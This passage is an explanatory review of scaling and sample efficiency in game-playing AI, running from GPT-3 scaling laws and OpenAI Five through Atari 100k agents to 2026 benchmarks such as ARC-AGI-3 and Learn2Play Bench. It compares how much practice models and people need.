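C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give a loss of 1.24, which is 28% lower. Gwern asked what a larger model would learn to do as a result and answered, "I don't know." He also listed ways the plan could have failed, such as needing more text than exists.

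Another difficulty is that the argument depends on variety in the training data at least as much as on scale. OpenAI Five had used about 800 petaflop/s-days, so GPT-3 took only about four and a half times as much computation. That is small compared with the difference in what they could do, which the training data seems to explain much better. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, makes variety an explicit condition. If the data is too simple, a model can learn it completely and then gain nothing more from scale. Self-play can have a related problem, as when it gave KataGo little practice with rings.

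Evidence from Go also undermines one of Gwern's examples, his claim that AlphaZero had reached superhuman play without "delusions" just by training a bigger model on a richer signal. KataGo learned in much the same way but still showed delusions about rings. More training on a single game evidently does not remove every delusion, though this is little evidence of what more varied training would do.

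If Gwern is right, scale can lead to general capability, but Dota was never good evidence for it. OpenAI Five showed that a simple algorithm could keep improving with more computation, but it lacked the varied training that he thinks produces generality. The case that scale leads to general capability therefore came to depend on language models.

### What each view led people to expect

Chollet thought more computation would produce more champions at particular games but would not improve the ability to handle new tasks unless researchers aimed at that ability directly. Marcus expected systems to need more built-in machinery as they moved away from board games. He also suspected that AlphaZero would need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size. That limit proved easy to remove, since David Wu trained a single KataGo network on several board sizes.

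Irpan doubted that better hardware would fix everything, but he thought reinforcement learning might work well as a final step, after another method had given the agent a reasonable starting point. After OpenAI Five beat OG, he remarked that people still took pride in learning from very few examples. If a machine did that impressively, he wrote, "we'll start running out of excuses about AI". Thirteen months after the match, GPT-3 began to learn text tasks from a few examples.

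Defenders of scaling expected it to keep overcoming apparent limits. In 2019, a commenter argued that OpenAI's approach clearly could not handle Dota's full cast of heroes. Gwern replied that it had once seemed just as clear that PPO would never get from one-against-one to the five-player game. His reaction to the agent's match against OG was mixed. He called it "a little disappointing" because OG never put the agent under enough pressure to show whether it had improved at long-term strategy.

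Sutton's essay led readers to expect that general methods would keep overtaking specialised ones as computation grew. GPT-3 fits that expectation because its programmers built in little knowledge of language, although it learned from an enormous amount of text in which people had already written down what they knew.

The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. In 2020, Gwern asked whether developers would soon be discussing planning agents that work on thousands of tasks, such as coding, and are built around much larger models trained on text, video and robot data. In May 2022, he wrote that "the curves have not bent". The answer to his 2020 question in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." His forecast has held up much better than the sceptical one.

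Some people still admire AlphaGo as an example of how to learn. In *Eric Jang*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Dwarkesh calls it "still the cleanest worked example of the primitives of intelligence", by which he means search, learning from experience and self-play. He is praising the method, which is compatible with everything Marcus and Chollet wrote about how little the trained program could do outside Go.

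## Has the need for so much practice shrunk since 2019?

Agents can now learn a new game with far less practice than the 45,000 years of Dota that OpenAI Five played. Some still start from scratch but learn more from each moment of play, and these have learned simple games in about two hours. Others are models given broad training beforehand, and the best of them now solve unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. But pre-training is itself an enormous amount of experience, so critics can argue that it moves the practice earlier without reducing it.

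### Learning Atari in two hours

The usual test for from-scratch agents is Atari 100k, which Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames per second, so the total is

100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds,

or slightly less than two hours. The usual allowance of 200 million frames is 500 times as long. Two hours is also roughly how long the professional games testers had practised before they set the human scores.

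Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) passed those scores with EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Its average over the 26 games was above 190%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. A few very high scores pulled that average up. The median was only slightly above 100%, so the agent still did worse than the tester in nearly half the games.

EfficientZero extends DeepMind's MuZero, which runs its tree search on its own learned predictions. After two hours of play, MuZero's predictions are too poor to be much use, partly because rewards are rare and give it little to learn from. EfficientZero also trains its prediction of each new situation to match the network's encoding of the actual next frame, so it learns from every frame, even when the score doesn't change. It predicts the total reward over the next few moves instead of the exact moment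 when each reward arrives. When it trains on old games, it searches again from positions in them, which partly corrects for an older policy having chosen the moves.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reached human level on the same test without tree search. Their agent used a much larger network and trained on its data many times. Such reuse had slowed or stopped learning in OpenAI's Dota experiments, but it worked here because the researchers periodically reset part of the network, which kept it from fitting too closely to its early experience. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 raised the average to about 243% of human level and the median to about 129%.

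Learning Atari games therefore never required the 200 million frames. But these agents still learn each new game from scratch, and Atari 100k doesn't test whether they would still play well after changes like those HackAtari makes. The much larger gaps that PlayTrain measured in 2026 came from older algorithms.

### Do larger networks need less practice?

Cobbe and colleagues noticed that larger networks learned Procgen games from less play. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) later measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen games, a one-on-one version of Dota and a simple artificial task.

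Game scores are awkward for this purpose because they can jump suddenly when an agent learns a trick. So the researchers measured skill by the least computation that any network in the family needs to reach a given score. They called this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it roughly follows

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters and E is the amount of play. The other symbols are positive constants that depend on the game and the training method.

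A larger N makes the first term smaller, so an agent can reach the same I with less play. However, the first term can't fall below zero, so even an infinitely large network needs a minimum amount of play. Suppose the two terms are equal and α_E is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. An infinitely large network would remove the first term, so the second could double and E could fall to a quarter of what it was. This fourfold saving would be useful but tiny compared with a ratio of 20,000 between OpenAI Five and a professional.

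Computation can replace practice in another way. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn simulated robot control from stored experience. When these agents made more updates for each new piece of data, they needed less data to reach the same skill, and the researchers could use small experiments to predict how much less. The extra updates required more computation, which may be worthwhile for a physical robot.

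### Training on many tasks first

The other route is to train on so many tasks that the agent learns how to learn. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) showed this on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, practised in a simulated 3D world where a program generated a vast number of tasks, each with its own goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember its earlier attempts.

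After training, the researchers froze the network and gave it new, hand-designed tasks. AdA tried things out, remembered what happened and improved over its first few attempts about as quickly as people did. Larger networks and larger collections of training tasks helped. But all the tasks took place in the same kind of world, so this experiment, like the CoinRun ones, provides little evidence about games of a completely different kind.

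### Seven games with hidden rules

Language models have much broader prior training. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people, agents trained from scratch and reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, on a set of games. The games take place on a small grid of coloured squares, and the player has to find out what each colour does. In one game the player pushes boxes into holes, and in another the player catches birds that flee. Each game has nine levels, and later levels add new rules.

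The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 32 people played while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers count twelve games, six for each of two groups, but the groups shared five of them, so there were only seven different games. The models received each position as text listing the objects' colours and coordinates. Their parameters never changed, so they could learn about a game only from the growing record of moves and reasoning in their input.

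In one run of the game Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 was given only the list of possible actions and the format for its replies. It identified the dark blue square as the player because the square moved when it pressed "up". By step 33 it had won the level and inferred that it should carry the orange object to the green one. DDQN, an agent trained from scratch and of the kind that first learned to play Atari games, typically needed 23,940 steps for a first win on a level of Zelda, compared with 62 for people.

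The researchers report two sets of success rates that differ a great deal:

| Player | Typical steps to a first win | Share of all levels won | Share in the supplementary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 75% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71 | 65% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78 | 55% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 | 11% | 50% |
| EMPA | 312 | 64% | 54% |
| EfficientZero V2, excluding warm-up | 173 | – | 80% |
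| DDQN | 4,657 | 28% | 47% |

The main text divides a model's wins by all 108 levels it could have played. The supplementary table averages the per-game rates and, judging by its numbers, counts only the levels a model reached. A model had to win a level twice in a row to move on, so a weak one got stuck early and never reached the harder levels. The main text's 65% is therefore the better measure of how much of the material DeepSeek V3.2 mastered. It slightly disadvantages the model in a comparison with people, who moved on after a minute whether or not they had won and could make up for a failure later.

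The step counts have a similar problem because they include only levels that the player won. Qwen3.5-9B appears to learn faster than people, but it won only 12 levels. The comparison is most informative for models like DeepSeek V3.2, which won nearly as many levels as people and took about as many steps.

The claim that deep reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more experience than people do holds for DDQN on average, though the gap varies from about four times in one game to almost 400 times in Zelda. For EfficientZero V2, the answer depends on whether the count includes practice on three easier levels that the researchers built for each game to get the agent started. Excluding that practice, the agent typically needs only two or three times as much experience as people. Including it, the agent's step counts are even further from people's than DDQN's are. Including it is fair,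 because the agent did play those levels.

Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA, a program they published in 2021, the full set of rules that games of this type can have. EMPA tracks how probable each rule is, updates the probabilities after every move and plans by simulating the game under the rules it rates as likely. It won almost as large a share of the levels as DeepSeek V3.2 but typically took about four times as many steps as people. Its results show that an agent needs little practice when someone has already listed the possible rules for it. Supplying such a list is close to what Marcus recommended, but the language models did at least as well without one.

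The models also had help from the prompt, which in the main comparison described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. Several of the tested games resemble famous ones, and the tested games' code was public before these models were trained. Replacing names with colours makes a game harder to recognise but doesn't hide its structure. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for what the models learned from training data.

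The models were less like people when repeating a success. After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, including the detours, even after describing a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

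The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a test based on his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test consists of 135 new games, 25 of them public. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player gets no instructions or stated goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

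The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many a person takes. For a level that a typical person finishes in h actions and the system finishes in a,

level score = (h / a)²,

with a cap of 115%. If h is 10, a system that also takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Official runs stop at five times the human figure, so a slower system gets nothing for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a system that finishes only the first level at human speed scores 6.7%.

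The score counts only actions that affect the game, however much a system computes between them, so it measures sample efficiency rather than the amount of computation used.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Squaring makes low scores even lower, but a model that efficiently finished every opening level and nothing else would have scored several times as much. A specialised system had done better in an earlier preview with only a few games, winning with 12.58%. It was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could search the game more efficiently.

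ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games.

ARC Prize also changed the scoring after launch. It changed h from the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level to the median among those who finished the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. One reason for the changes was that a single lucky human run could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize reports that they raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later progress. But they change what a score of 100% means, since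 matching the median is easier than matching the second-best player.

### From under 1% to 100%

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. People then began to argue about the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model could read its short notes but had to work out much of the game again on each turn.

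OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised long records instead of cutting them off. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted this kind of change because the settings were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less fair when each uses its own settings.

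In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which are kept from the public but exposed to outside companies' models during testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. With OpenAI's settings and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they began to finish the games.

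Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses. The objection is right, but the fair comparison, between 7.8% and 62.7%, still shows a very large improvement in two months. The title also overstates the harness's role. The harness supplied memory, but the model had to discover the rules, and the previous model with similar memory settings had reached only 38.3% on the easier public games.

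OpenAI's settings also seem closer to what the human testers had, since people can remember what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because the harness treats all companies alike, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general system should cope with it. That makes the harness useful for ranking models, but a poor way to measure how much practice a model needs when it can remember what it has learned.

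Other companies soon caught up. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Many cheaper models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small, for example, solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.6% on the games.

Systems that run on modest hardware did well when people prepared them for the task. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required entries to work offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56% in results released on 4 December. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes Frieder's own entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on one graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected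 guesses and useful scripts in files. The system doesn't train on the test games.

These methods resemble EMPA's, except that the model comes up with the possible rules itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues made the resemblance explicit in July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. The 99% is somewhat generous, because they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. The score also covers only the public games, which are easier and which developers can study.

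### Learning over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 measures how agents handle a game on their first encounter. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they improve when they play the same game five or ten times. Its 20 text games have hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not, so a model that relies on what it already knows about offices will do badly.

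The researchers compared the agents with college students, 21 to 30 for each game. They expressed each player's best score over the repeated attempts as a percentage of a reference score close to the best possible. Across the games, the best student in each averaged 84.3%, Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own harness, averaged 81.8%, and the average student scored 43.6%.

Li and colleagues conclude that top players still outperform the best agent. But the players' 84.3 combines the results of different winners from different games, whom the researchers picked after seeing the results, while the agent's 81.8 is its average over three runs of every game. Averaged over all attempts, the agent also scored higher than those winners, 62.3 compared with 53.5. The winners improved slightly faster from one attempt to the next, and people in general varied their strategies more. The agent clearly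 does better than a typical person.

Scores also depended on the harness here. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.5 in OpenCode, a general coding harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's own harness. Some agents learned more slowly when the characters and layouts changed between attempts, even though the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when everything stayed fixed and by 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5's gain fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Weaker agents sometimes remembered what had worked, such as the first dish on a menu, without finding out why.

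### Has the practice moved into pre-training?

Critics can reply that none of these models is new to games. Their training data included rules, strategy guides and program code, and their developers trained them to solve problems step by step. On this view, the models need few moves in a new game because the practice took place earlier, during training.

The amount is certainly large. Alibaba trained Qwen3, the predecessor of the Qwen models in *Reason to Play*, on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. That is roughly 27 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need

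27 trillion ÷ (250 × 60 × 16 × 365) ≈ 308,000 years.

This figure measures reading rather than play, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play. But it does show that, over their whole training, these models still need more experience than people do. The total experience a learner needs when starting from nothing has not obviously shrunk.

The need has shrunk if it is measured as practice per new task. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice made it skilled at one game. A pre-trained model uses the same 308,000 years of reading for every game in these tests, as well as for writing code and answering questions. If pre-training takes an amount of experience P and each new task takes a further c, the average over n tasks is P/n + c. As n grows, P/n approaches zero, leaving c, which is a few dozen or a few hundred moves in these games. People likewise draw on childhood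 and evolution for each new task they learn.

A narrower version of the objection, that developers may have trained their models on games very similar to the test, is harder to dismiss. ARC-AGI-3's designers believe that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether on purpose or not. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The model would then need little practice during the test because it had already trained on very similar puzzles to each one.

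ARC Prize tried to prevent this by keeping most of the games private and making them different from the public ones. Nobody outside the companies can check what the models trained on, so training on lookalike games may explain part of the jump between July and September, but probably not all of it. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Learn2Play Bench (76.2 versus 57.0 in the same harness), and those games use text, have different kinds of rules and come from a different team.

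Learn2Play Bench also helps to separate what a model already knows from what it learns by playing. In one condition, Claude Opus 5 kept no memory between attempts. Its best scores still averaged 53.4, so prior knowledge and reasoning within a single attempt were enough to beat the average student. But its scores fell by about 5 points between its early and late attempts. When it was given the full record of its earlier attempts, its scores rose by about 11 points instead, so it was also learning from the games.

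An agent that needs few moves can still need a lot of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved. The models need less practice partly because they do more computation between moves, which is a good trade when mistakes do serious harm and there is plenty of time.

### Games that do not wait

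All three recent tests give the models time to think before each move. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 changes until the player acts, a choice its designers made to test reasoning rather than reflexes. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are also deterministic and have fixed goals. Learn2Play Bench is deterministic too, but *Reason to Play* includes enemies that move at random. In those games, the smaller models sometimes repeated a route that had worked before without adjusting for an enemy that had moved.

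Dota and StarCraft keep running while a player thinks. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 12,115 characters of reasoning before its first move in Zelda. That is about 3,000 tokens, which would take 30 seconds at 100 tokens per second. OpenAI Five made about 225 decisions in 30 seconds of play. DeepSeek wrote far less once it had a plan, often a few short sentences per move, but even that would be too slow for a fight in Dota.

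OpenAI's own examples of GPT-5.6 Sol playing commercial games don't show whether it can play in real time, because Pokémon FireRed, Slay the Spire 2 and Baba Is You all let the player think between moves. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested models in real time on *VideoGameBench*, a set of popular games from the 1990s. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the test. It completed 1.6% of an easier version that paused while the model was thinking, so speed was not its only problem. These results predate the improvements of 2026 and are weak evidence about current models.

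A model might get around the delay by writing a program that plays for it. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a separate solver for each game, including one that predicted where moving guards would go. Such a program can react in milliseconds, and the model can revise it between games. A Dota program would be much harder to write than a maze solver, because it would need to handle thousands of possible actions and an opponent who adapts. None of these tests shows a pre-trained model reaching professional level at a fast real-time game after only a few hours of practice.
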